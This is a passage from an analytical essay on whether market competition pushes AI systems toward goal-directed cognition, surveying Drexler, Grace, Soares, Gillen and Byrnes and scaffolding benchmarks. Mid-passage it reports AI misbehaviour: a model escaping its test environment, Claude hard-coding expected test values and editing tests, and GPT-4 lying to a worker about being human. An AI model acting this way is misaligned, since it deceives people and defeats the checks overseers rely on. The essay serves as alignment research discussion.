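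Drexler points out that when agents do learn from action, the learning need not happen inside any one of them. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with one whose maker pooled the experience of the whole fleet. With N cars on the road, the maker collects experience N times as fast as a single car would, and can spread the cost of training over all of them. Each car is then a product that receives updates, and does not need to gather experience for its own future use. This is a good reason to doubt that competition favours individual agents with lasting projects of their own. It also supports the training claim, because the maker learns from its cars' driving.

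Drexler did not foresee how much different services would have in common. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later critique that still accepts much of his account, his report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses, and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler maintains that his abstract picture fits reality quite well, even though language models are far from anything he anticipated.

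Drexler has a point about the products, since one model can run many services with separate jobs. But sharing a model weakens his argument about goals. If a translator, a programming agent and an auditor all run on the same weights, a standing goal in those weights would be present in all three. The limits on each job would constrain what the goal could achieve, but they would not show that it was absent. The auditor also could not provide the independent check on the programming agent that Drexler hoped for, because he expected such checks to depend on diversity among the systems.

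### Keeping the goal in writing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that an AI agent's goals should be in the scaffold rather than the weights. They define a language agent as a language model together with files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The surrounding program determines when to show the model these sentences and what to do with its output.

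Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where Park and colleagues placed a number of such agents. Each agent begins with a written backstory that includes its occupation and goals. The program adds whatever the agent observes to a file, and the model rates each memory's importance and its current relevance. The model sometimes draws general conclusions from the memories, which go into the same file. Each day it also writes a plan for the agent, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading people to vote for him.

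Anyone can open the file to see what Sam is trying to do, or edit it to have him do something else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this avoids two familiar failures of reinforcement learning. In the first, a developer rewards the wrong thing. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A developer could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one. In the second, the system comes to value a means for its own sake. Other researchers trained a system to use keys to open chests in a place where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would understand that spare keys are useless.

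The evidence on this last point is mixed. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, a model whose prompt stated its goal usually left a useless key alone, but not always, and nobody could have found that tendency by reading the prompt.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the possibility that a future model might have goals of its own. Asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly served them. They give several reasons not to worry much:

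- Nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead.
- The model's weights do not change while the agent runs. To pursue a long plan, the model would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.
- A less advanced model could review each plan and block the dangerous ones.

The claim that the model does not know it is controlling an agent is hard to maintain for today's products, because the prompt usually lists the available tools and a model with agentic training has had a lot of practice using them. The point about memory holds for a detailed plan, but a standing goal would be in the weights every time the scaffold called the model, so the model could favour that goal a little in each answer without remembering anything. Having a second model review the plans would help more, but it takes time and money. When Goldstein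 and Kirk-Giannini posted the argument on a forum, one commenter pointed out that Paul Christiano, who had worked on a related scheme, proposed protections for the underlying model that came at a significant cost.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to do well in the market because such agents are capable, easy to instruct and easy to understand. But they concede that these agents may struggle with work that requires know-how or experimentation. If the agents fall behind on such work, developers will have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning instead. The two philosophers would respond by confining that training to modules for narrow tasks, such as using a particular tool. Their case against the training claim therefore depends on how well agents perform with written goals and untrained habits, which the claim's supporters dispute.

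### Where control sits

A developer can keep more than the goal outside the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* considers whether permissions, memory, checks, stopping rules and recovery from errors sit inside or outside it. The paper describes three design pathways, which differ mainly in how they divide these functions between people or ordinary software (exogenous control) and the learned system (endogenous control). An invented example, ordering stock for a shop, shows the difference.

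| Pathway | Where control sits | Ordering stock | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded service | Mostly with people and institutions | The model forecasts sales, and the manager places the orders. | Bad or persuasive advice; managers who stop checking it |
| Cartesian agent | Split between model and scaffold | The model proposes orders, and the scaffold enforces a budget and sends them. | Sensitivity to details of the scaffold; errors that build up over long tasks |
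| Integrated agent | Mostly in the learned system | The system has learned when to order, when to look for more information and how to recover from mistakes. | Harder to constrain or inspect |

Bounded services are close to Tool AI. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* counts both Drexler's services and Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues, as bounded services. A Scientist AI would build explanations of the world and report how uncertain it was about them. It could also serve as a guardrail against systems that act more freely. People would still decide whether to act, but its advice could change what they believe and which options they consider.

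Most current agents follow the middle pathway. Integrated agents should cope better where conditions change quickly and feedback is plentiful, but they need a lot of data and engineering and are much less common. For now, firms can sell autonomy while keeping a good deal of control in ordinary software.

The boundary's location does not depend on how the developer trained the model. This supports the view that the pressure stops at products, because a firm can sell an agent without handing control to the model. But it also means that nobody can infer what is in the weights from a well-designed scaffold. The budget limit in the shop, for example, works the same way whether or not the model has a standing goal.

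According to the paper, the boundary may not stay where it is. If agents with external controls become reliable over long tasks and stop depending on small details of the scaffold, developers will have less reason to move control into the model. However, the paper predicts that control will gradually move into the model as learning replaces hand-written rules, unless there are deliberate efforts to prevent it. Developers may also sell the model and its scaffold as a single product, which would hide the boundary from customers.

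Moving control into the model would be a setback for anyone who relies on external controls, but a model can take over that control without acquiring goals. For example, it may retry failed commands purely out of habit. This shift directly supports the claim about training, but it supports the claim about cognition only if such habits are not enough for the work.

### How much optimisation customers want

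Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that customers may prefer habits. She starts from the ideal of a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best promotes its goal, given what it believes. No physical system can do this, because the calculation is too hard. She calls real systems that push towards a goal "pseudo-agents", and they lie on something like a spectrum. It runs from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also controls the windows, and then much further to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, buying research and running a mining empire.

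Grace calls a system a weak pseudo-agent if it makes some outcome much more likely while acting less like a maximiser than people do. It might never look for new ways to bring the outcome about. Her example is a robot that tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes. If it is in the hallway, it moves north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough well-chosen reflexes, the robot gets the house tidy, although nothing in it aims at tidiness. Grace expects no pressure on such a robot to pursue the goal more consistently, since it has no reflex that would lead it to think about improving itself.

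Nobody could write out all those reflexes by hand, because thirty yes-or-no facts about a room already allow more than a billion combinations. A trained network avoids the problem by responding in similar ways to similar rooms, though the robot would still do badly in a house unlike any it had been trained for. Grace guesses that the machine learning of her time produced something closer to reflexes than to maximisation.

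Customers may accept that limitation because stronger optimisation has side effects. Few people can state exactly what they want, and a system that ingeniously pursues a slightly wrong version of it will go further wrong than one that sticks to familiar methods. Grace therefore thinks the market will settle on a level of optimisation that gives users much of what they want without side effects bad enough to outweigh the benefit. As a small piece of evidence, she notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

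Suppose, using invented figures, that the reflex robot saves its owner £1,000 a year and breaks £50 worth of things, a net gain of £950. A more inventive robot saves £1,300 but throws out £500 worth of possessions that it mistakes for clutter, a net gain of £800. The owner will buy the reflex robot. But if £400 of the damage is to neighbours' property and the owner does not have to pay for it, the inventive robot is worth £1,200 to the owner, who will buy it instead. Grace qualifies her argument in the same way, saying that the market will probably favour more agency than is good for society because some of the harm falls on others. Her argument is also weaker if developers find ways to prevent the damage, since an inventive robot that did no damage would be worth more to its owner than the reflex robot.

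A commenter on Shah's post raised a similar disagreement, objecting that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", whereas any alternative has to be both efficient and safe, and competition may push it towards goal-directedness anyway. Shah replied that a chance of catastrophe makes a system less efficient, so the alternatives have a lower standard to meet. He admitted that developers might underestimate that chance, or build the system anyway because they were in a race. Markets can deal more easily with the side effects Grace has in mind, because they are common and buyers notice them.

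Jenner and Treutlein, in a reply to Grace, argue that weak pseudo-agents can handle only some of the work people will want done. They agree that a system could drive a car without doing anything dangerous. But some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are beyond what anyone can do today. Any system that reliably achieves one of these must, almost by definition, find new methods. Jenner and Treutlein think the danger comes from these new methods, since many will include steps such as gathering resources or manipulating people.

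Competition can also make an easy objective hard. An AI that places advertisements well might be enough to win an election, until the other side gets one too. Each side then has to beat an opponent with a powerful AI, so each improvement on one side raises the standard for the other. Grace expects side effects to put buyers off. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people will mostly avoid systems they know to be harmful, but they worry about harm that nobody notices in time, and about safety methods that work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

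### What a new route requires

The reply succeeds as a claim about behaviour. If people want results that no existing method can deliver, a system that reliably delivers them must do something new, and a fixed stock of familiar routines would not be enough. But this may not cover much of the market, because most paid work consists of things that somebody already knows how to do. Grace's robot could be worth buying to tidy houses even if no such robot ever cures a disease.

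In their reply, Jenner and Treutlein do not say what must happen inside the model. They deliberately define goal-directedness by behaviour, as reliably ensuring that some objective is achieved. They expect such systems to represent their goals explicitly and internally, but they offer no argument for this and do not need it for their case about risk. Where an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, they apply their argument to the combined system of AI and people. That is compatible with Shah's claim that efficiency requires only the combined system to have goals.

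New routes can also come from components that do not search for them. Suppose a model predicts how strongly each of ten million molecules will bind to a protein. An ordinary program sorts the predictions, and chemists test the best hundred. The resulting drug may be one that no chemist would have thought of, but the model only made the same kind of prediction ten million times. The sorting program and the people who decided what to test carried out the search. Natural selection is a more extreme case, since it produced wings without any representation of flight.

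Searches like these work when people can easily try or score many candidates. An election happens only once, so a campaign cannot test ten million strategies on the voters. A system that finds a new way to win has to estimate the results of different strategies and choose between them before it acts. So for objectives that allow few trials, Jenner and Treutlein's argument does give some support to the cognition claim, because some part of the system must represent the outcome and select actions to achieve it.

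That part could still be outside the model. In AlphaGo it was ordinary code, which could look ahead because the rules of Go are exact. Nobody can write exact rules for an election, but a language model's knowledge could take their place. A scaffold could prompt the model for fifty strategies, prompt it in separate calls to predict the result of each, and then compare the predictions and choose the best strategy. Such a system would be slower than a model that compared strategies internally, and it might miss strategies that only make sense as a whole. These drawbacks might lose customers, but the need for new routes does not by itself show that they would.

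## The case that the pressure reaches cognition

A scaffold can search for a plan by calling the model repeatedly, but only if somebody knows in advance what to search for. On long real-world jobs, nobody knows beforehand which problems will come up. Several writers conclude that success on such jobs requires something in the AI that keeps aiming at the outcome. Some of their arguments don't depend on developers using agentic training.

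### Plans that nobody can write in advance

Nate Soares, who has led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the institute Karnofsky criticised), argues that skill at long tasks and something like wanting are more or less the same property. When he wrote, language models did badly at long projects, such as large-scale engineering or a heavily foreshadowed series of novels, and they also seemed to want very little. Some people thought this should embarrass anyone who had predicted agents. Soares replied that he expected wanting to appear along with the missing skill.

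His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A long task requires steering the real world into a particular state that is hard to reach.
2. The world is large, mostly out of sight and full of surprises, so something will upset any plan.
3. A system that drifts towards a new target after each surprise will rarely reach the original one.
4. A system that reliably succeeds must therefore get around each obstacle and return to the same target.
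5. Judged by behaviour alone, a system that keeps returning to a target in this way wants it.

Soares illustrates the last step with an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares finds the argument almost tautological because its last step is a definition. He uses "wanting" to mean what the first section called behavioural goal-directedness, and does not claim that the AI's internal states resemble human desire. He finds it hard to imagine such a system without fairly strong optimisation somewhere inside it, but the five steps do not establish that.

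A separate remark by Soares about planning comes closer to doing so. Suppose a research project consists of 20 experiments, each with three possible results, and each result affects what to try next. A complete plan would need instructions for about 3.5 billion possible sequences of results, while a researcher who thinks after each experiment has only 20 results to deal with. The complete plan would also take far too long to prepare, because surprising results often call for new concepts, and the planner would have to work these out for billions of results that never occur. He regards a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan that is too large to write down.

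This rules out a script but not habits, which respond to whatever situation comes up, as the reflexes of Grace's tidying robot do. The argument therefore works only where surprises are so unfamiliar that no trained response fits them. That is plausible for scientific research and for Jenner and Treutlein's hard objectives, but a job can last for months and involve only surprises of a familiar kind.

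### Answering without wanting

Paul Christiano objected that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. It can use the same skills to answer a question about Y, so whoever writes the question controls what the system works towards. Even if this counts as wanting, Christiano argues, it isn't enough to support the usual arguments about AI risk, which depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He thinks Soares's argument is persuasive mostly because it switches between two senses of "want".

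Another participant answered with an earlier comment by Soares. If someone asks an oracle for the full plan of a long project, it may find no plan or run out of memory and time, and either way it is useless. It may return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, and then that reasoner's goals are what matter. Or it may need each observation as it arrives and give only the next action, which people may not understand. In that case, the "oracle" is steering the project itself. Soares notes that even in chess, nobody could build an oracle that gives all its moves before the game starts.

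People can use an oracle that gives one action at a time to pursue a goal Y by asking at each point which action would best lead to it. A scaffold already does this whenever it adds the latest result to the prompt and calls the model again. One critic saw no reason to worry about such an oracle, but asking it many times doesn't seem very different from asking once.

I think the distinction between task goals and standing goals settles most of this dispute. To answer well in an unfamiliar situation, the model has to represent Y and select an action because it would help bring Y about, which is goal-directed cognition. But the question supplies Y, and the model stops steering toward Y if the scaffold stops asking about it. One of Soares's defenders accepted something close to this. He replied that a system that wanted only what people prompted it to want would be very safe, but would still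 count as wanting. So Soares's argument supports the cognition claim for long and unfamiliar work, but it doesn't show that the model has a standing goal.

The model might not even aim at Y. The same critic imagined training an AI for six-month projects by having a person review one hour of its work at a time and rate how well its actions seem to serve the project. Six months of ordinary working hours would yield about 1,000 ratings, whereas scoring the final outcome would yield only one. The model might learn to choose actions that a reviewer would expect to work, without aiming at the result six months later. The critic admitted that such a model might perform worse. If it performed much worse, competition would favour training on outcomes. But the reviews would happen only during training, so they would not slow down the finished product.

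Soares makes another claim, for which he says he offers even less argument. A system must pursue some target to do well at long tasks, but that target need not be the one its developers trained it on. Humans evolved to want good meals, warmth and admiring friends, and among early humans these wants led to many descendants. Then people invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

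This would explain how training could create a standing goal that nobody chose, but the analogy is imperfect. Human wants could stay fixed because evolution selected for them by the same measure in every generation. A developer who trains a model on thousands of different tasks changes the target with each task, so a model that kept pursuing the target of an earlier task would do badly. Only a goal that is useful in nearly all the tasks, such as removing obstacles or getting work to count as complete, could easily become a standing goal.

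### Drive as a by-product

If Anyone Builds It, the site that accompanies Soares and Yudkowsky's later book, argues that developers will produce driven systems whether or not they intend to. Developers train AI systems rather than design their behaviour piece by piece, and training rewards whatever scores well, including any cheating that escapes notice. As training makes models more effective, it also tends to make them "more driven".

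The site supports this with three cases. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when coding, sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests. Some users said it also hid its hard-coded answers in other files. In the third case, GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When prompted to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment.

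GPT-4's reasoning is the best evidence here of goal-directed cognition, because in it the model identified an obstacle and chose a lie to get past it, though the goal came from its task. Claude's cheating, which neither Anthropic nor the users wanted, is better evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody requested. But Claude could have cheated out of habit, if similar shortcuts had scored well before.

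According to this argument, customers who want an effective model get a driven one, whether or not they want the drive. However, a customer who finds fake solutions in the code has a good reason to switch to a competitor, so the market also pushes developers to remove the drive that people can see. This pressure doesn't affect cheating that neither customers nor developers notice, which is the kind the site expects training to reward.

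The site also cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, defined by how long the tasks take a person. This length has grown exponentially, and the site argues that longer tasks require more initiative. That is probably true on average, but length is a rough guide. Checking a thousand invoices takes a person days but might require almost no initiative, far less than an afternoon spent rescuing a failed experiment.

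### Ability without agentic training

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, used to think that the danger in language models came from reinforcement learning. He believed that a model that only predicts text had no goals of its own, and that a small amount of further training would not change this much. He concluded that developers could safely use such models to build superhuman assistants, and said so in a public talk to people learning about alignment. He now thinks he made two mistakes.

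The first was to assume that future models would be useful in the same way as present ones. The models he knew did useful work without seeming to choose actions for their outcomes. He now believes that a model able to do research must have what amounts to goal-directed cognition, because nothing else could overcome new obstacles.

His second mistake was to judge the danger by the amount of reinforcement learning. An invented example shows why he changed his mind. Suppose 10 of 100 models trained only to predict text have goal-directed cognition, and so do 60 of 100 agentically trained models. Someone who knows only a model's training method should expect such cognition much more often in the second group. But suppose a model can do research if and only if it has goal-directed cognition. Then anyone who sees a model do research already knows it has such cognition, and learning its training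 method adds nothing.

The cognition claim could therefore be true even if the training claim were false. If prediction alone were the cheapest way to build a model that can do research, competition would give developers no reason to use agentic training, but on Gillen's view their models would still have goal-directed cognition. So a firm that avoided reinforcement learning for safety would not prevent goal-directed cognition once its model could do research.

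The example depends heavily on the "only if". Suppose another 20 of the agentically trained models could do research by habit alone. Then only 60 of the 80 capable models in that group would have goal-directed cognition, compared with all 10 in the other group. Training would matter again, because a capable model with agentic training would be less likely to have goal-directed cognition than one without it. Gillen mostly asserts the premise that rules this out. The best support for it is Soares's argument about unfamiliar surprises.

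One commenter thought that people could get a lot of research out of AI without reaching the point that worries Gillen. He cited the AI Scientist, a scaffold from Sakana AI that takes a language model through a research project, and thought some of its papers were roughly good enough for a workshop. Another participant, who had spent about a month trying to get intellectual work out of AI systems, replied that papers of that quality were useless. Gillen answered that his argument applies to any system with human-level generality, not only to superhuman ones.

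A different commenter asked whether Gillen meant a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context or one that can work towards different goals depending on the context. The commenter thought that great ability required only the flexible kind, and that a fixed goal was much more obviously dangerous. Gillen partly agreed but called the flexible state unstable. For example, someone who chases ice cream whenever they see it gets less done and will try to stop, and someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed on Wednesday. Research requires at least some long-term goals, and Gillen expects these to create pressure to merge or remove goals that get in their way.

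These examples assume a person who persists from day to day and already cares about money. A model that starts each job with fixed weights and an empty record has no later self that could be annoyed. The pressure Gillen describes is more plausible for a system that keeps memories between jobs or learns from its own work. Commercial pressure also pushes in the other direction, since an assistant that carried one customer's goal into the next customer's job would be a bad product.

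### What an imitator has to learn

Shah offered imitation as an example of an agent without goals. A commenter objected that the person being copied may have goals. To predict what that person would do in a new situation, the imitator seems to need the same sort of computation as the person. An imitator that can't cope with new situations is more like a tool than an agent.

Shah accepted part of this. He said that an imitator might be about as goal-directed as a human, and that humans are not entirely goal-directed. But he thought goals adopted from a user were different. An assistant that pursues X because its user does, and switches to Y when the user switches, was never really aiming at X and would have less reason to protect X from interference. If it found a new kind of resource, the assistant would take it only if it was confident that the user would, and would otherwise look for more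 evidence.

When questioned, Shah said he meant an imitator that keeps learning from its user. He agreed that a network trained while the user pursued X, and then not trained further, would probably go on pursuing X. He also said that current imitation methods would generalize unpredictably to the new resource. The network might take it, leave it, or burn it so that nobody could have it. Most commercial language models are more like this network than the imitator Shah had in mind, because their weights stay fixed while people use them, though a prompt can still change their goal.

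Imitation does not always require copying the original computation. AlphaGo's imitation network, which did no search, suggests that habits can reproduce much of what a planner does, with some loss of ability.

Sometimes a good predictor has to do more than the people it learns from. In the discussion of Gillen's view, one participant gave the example of a hash, a function that scrambles a message in a way that is easy to compute but hard to undo. Someone writing a web page might scramble a message and print the scrambled version before the original. To predict the rest of the page, a model has to undo the scrambling, which the writer never had to do. A model might learn to do this if the hash is weak enough. With a strong hash it would fail, so training on prediction rewards such extra ability only where learning it is feasible.

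The objection is therefore strong for new situations and weaker for familiar ones. It also makes Gwern's worry about GPT-3 more specific, since such a model learns from text that includes the words of many people who were trying to get something done.

### Imitation up to a point

Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that if an AI ran innovative companies for years or invented new sciences, it could not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. He thinks only two explanations are realistic. The first is what he calls consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, as reinforcement-learning agents and planning programs do. The second is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does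 it.

Byrnes argues that consequentialist systems are ruthless by default because their algorithms search for any way to raise a score. If the programmer penalises lying, the system learns to avoid getting caught lying. Systems that imitate people lack this tendency because most of the people they imitate are not ruthless. He believes that present language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, which would explain why they are usually pleasant. But he doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what humans already know. There is an enormous market for AI that can go further, so he expects developers either to give language models the full power of consequentialism or to replace them with something that has it.

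To show what he means by going further, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside training data. The models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. Byrnes argues that only a method grounded in consequences could work indefinitely, and that it would gradually replace the original human text as an influence on the models.

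Even if this is right, little paid work resembles the box. Customers can supply new data, check results and correct mistakes, and most do not need a civilisation's worth of discoveries. The argument applies best to firms that want AI to do open-ended research with little human help.

One commenter, Levoso, wondered whether a system could invent things through short jobs and good notes, just as competent people who forgot everything after an hour might still invent almost anything if they wrote enough down. The idea is close to Shah's services that each work for an hour. Byrnes replied by imagining that nobody had invented linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and that a long line of capable people each got one hour to work on it before passing on their notes. Byrnes thinks they would fail, because absorbing the concepts well enough to add to them takes much more than an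 hour. This is a serious problem for dividing research into short services, though less so for work based on concepts that the model already has in its weights.

Levoso also questioned the sharp division between consequentialism and imitation. Humans pursue consequences, and most are not ruthless, so a model that imitated them well enough might learn to invent things with the same restraint. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying some branch of mathematics, but cannot use such examples to learn the general process that changed him. He accepts that consequentialism need not be ruthless, since evolution gave humans social instincts, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

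### How much comes from imitation

Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that present models rely mostly on imitation. This claim lets him treat their good behaviour as weak evidence about later systems. He compares learning from text, including examples that experts write, with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. He accepts that the reinforcement learning is very important in practice.

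Byrnes argues on theoretical grounds that checking a finished answer gives a model very little information, whereas it can learn something from every word of text. He suggests that if reinforcement learning used half the computing power, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information. He also points out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable. Reinforcement learning generally rewards only the final answer, which does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so he would expect the reasoning of a model that owed most of its ability to such training to drift toward gibberish.

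He also measures each contribution by how much it raises the chance of completing a task:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

In one hypothetical case, imitation raises the chance of success from almost zero to 0.1%. If the starting chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, that is a gain of 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90%, which adds only about 10 bits.

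An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is usually worthless to a customer, while one that succeeds nine times in ten may be worth a lot. Competition can therefore force developers to use agentic training even if it supplies only a tiny share of the bits, so Byrnes's claim does not refute the training claim.

Reinforcement learning also contributes more when the job is longer. Byrnes discusses a problem with 20 consecutive steps, where the model gets each step right 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and 95% afterwards. The chance of getting all 20 right rises from 1 in 10²⁰ to about 36%, a gain of roughly 65 bits. Byrnes would answer that an untrained model would be even less likely to succeed at a longer job, so imitation still contributes more than reinforcement learning.

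Other commenters objected to the measure. One pointed out that a model's goals and ways of reasoning might take up very little information and still matter far more than thousands of facts about bakeries. Byrnes mostly agreed but added that imitation produces goal-like behaviour too. A model trained only on text might continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. Once it has tools, the same prediction can lead it to fetch the coat. This is a good answer, but it makes the line between imitation and consequentialism harder to draw.

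Another commenter argued that a model's internal workings could have changed a lot even if its reasoning is still readable, since mathematicians also write up strange new insights in ordinary words. Byrnes replied that he meant only to rule out a total transformation. Levoso objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so older evidence that it plays a small role may soon be out of date. Byrnes warns that several of the studies he cites are old by the field's standards and did not use the most advanced models.

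### What the arguments predict

These arguments lead to different expectations about models that already exist.

| Argument | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares on long tasks | Systems that complete longer and less predictable jobs return to their target more reliably after setbacks, whatever their training. | For his claim about behaviour, almost nothing, since it is close to a definition. For the cognition claim, a system that does such jobs by habit. |
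| If Anyone Builds It on drive | More effective models take more initiative that nobody asked for. | Newer models that are much more effective but cheat and overstep no more often. |
| Gillen on research ability | Every model that can do research has goal-directed cognition, with or without agentic training. | A model that does original research by habit. |
| The imitation objection | A model trained only on text already works towards goals when it imitates people who have them. | A model that imitates such people well in new situations without representing their goals. |
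| Byrnes on ruthlessness | Models mostly have human-like faults, and become more ruthless as they owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning. | A capable model that learned by reinforcement alone and is not ruthless. |

One critic of Soares tried to turn the disagreement into a forecast. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025, AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant pointed out that he had not defined "tool-like", which was what they disagreed about. A good novel would settle very little, because a model could write one using goal-directed cognition about the plot without having any standing goal.

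Byrnes mentions recent mathematical results from language models, including one on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. If these results count as research, Gillen's prediction already applies to the models that produced them and implies that those models have goal-directed cognition. Byrnes can explain the same results as small steps from human concepts, with reinforcement learning improving the choice of which familiar method to try.

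Byrnes offers Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot as support for his prediction. He says its developers used imitation and no reinforcement learning, and that it misbehaved badly but in a very human way. He contrasts this with the ruthless pursuit of goals that he sometimes sees in later models. A single chatbot is weak evidence, especially as later models differ from it in many other ways. Byrnes has also said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model by reinforcement learning alone and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's reasoning became unrecognisable in any language and the model still behaved well.

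A useful test would compare two models with equal research ability, one of which gained much more of that ability from reinforcement learning. Gillen would expect both models to have goal-directed cognition, and Byrnes would expect the one with more reinforcement learning to be more ruthless. Both predictions could be right, because a system can choose actions for their consequences without being ruthless. Such a pair of models would be hard to find, because developers use reinforcement learning to make their models more capable.

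## How much of the gain comes from scaffolding

If a good scaffold could make an ordinary model as useful as one with agentic training, a firm could sell competitive agents without paying for the training. Researchers have tested part of this many times by running one model in several scaffolds and several models in one scaffold, mostly on programming tasks, which a computer can score.

### The wrappers of 2023

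The first popular agents relied almost entirely on scaffolding to work as agents. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, took a goal from the user, such as researching a market and writing a report on it. It then ran GPT-4 in the usual scaffold loop, with web search as one of its tools. As far as outsiders knew, OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 to work this way.

AutoGPT attracted huge interest but rarely finished long tasks. Users complained that it repeated searches, lost track of what it had already done and ran up bills. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes a similar weakness in open-ended loops generally, which explore widely but can drift and become expensive as the record of the run grows.

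Results from WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites, suggest that AutoGPT's loop and its model were both at fault. GPT-4 completed 14.9% of the tasks with little more than a connection to the browser, and 33.0% with the best scaffold that Guo and colleagues list for it. The later GPT-4o completed 13.1% with a basic setup and 54.6% with its best listed scaffold, and one specialised agent built on GPT-5 reached 71.2%. These numbers come from separate reports that differ in prompts, search budgets and sometimes training data, so the gaps don't measure the effect of scaffolding alone. Still, AutoGPT would probably have performed much better on GPT-4 with a better loop, though not well enough to be left unattended.

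### Three models in three scaffolds

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a much cleaner comparison. Three open-weight models each attempted 642 tasks once in each of three scaffolds, with 50 minutes per attempt, for a total of 5,778 runs. Each task requires a change to a real code repository, and hidden tests check whether the change works. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

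| Tasks solved | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 the scaffold hardly mattered. Inkling, the weakest of the three, did 7.5 points worse in Pi than in OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also worked out how much of the variance in success each factor explained. The task explained 32%, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the remainder was variation between runs that none of these factors accounts for. So the model mattered about nine times as much as the scaffold, and neither seems to have mattered much. But both impressions depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose. For a factor with k equally common options, the share is

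$$\text{share} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(p_j-\bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where p_j is the success rate with option j and p̄ is the overall success rate. The numerator grows as the options move apart. The denominator is the total variance of a result that can only be success or failure. The three models averaged 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, which gives a share of 2.6%, close to the published figure.

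The choice of model accounts for a small share because the three models are about equally good at these tasks. If an older model that solved only 20% of the tasks replaced GLM-5.3, that share would rise to about 55%, even though Kimi K3 and Inkling would perform as before.

The scaffold's share of the gain also looks small when scaffolds are compared only with each other. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 coding scaffolds and found that they control a run in very different ways, from a fixed sequence of steps to a tree search over candidate repairs. But every scaffold that gives the model any autonomy lets it read, search, edit and run code. Comparing these scaffolds can show which is best but not how much a scaffold adds, because without one the model could not open the repository.

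*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were much further apart. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on scientific tasks in eight domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown substances, for more than 25,000 runs in total. Each model worked in two simple scaffolds, alternating written thoughts with actions in one and calling tools in a fixed format in the other. The researchers measured each model's reasoning ability with separate test questions and used it to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

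These are shares of the explained part only. On the same basis, Dan and colleagues' figures come to about 8% for the model and 1% for the scaffold. The model's share is five times as large in one study as in the other, roughly what one would expect from a wider spread of models. The scaffold's share is small in both, but two plain scaffolds are unlikely to produce a large one.

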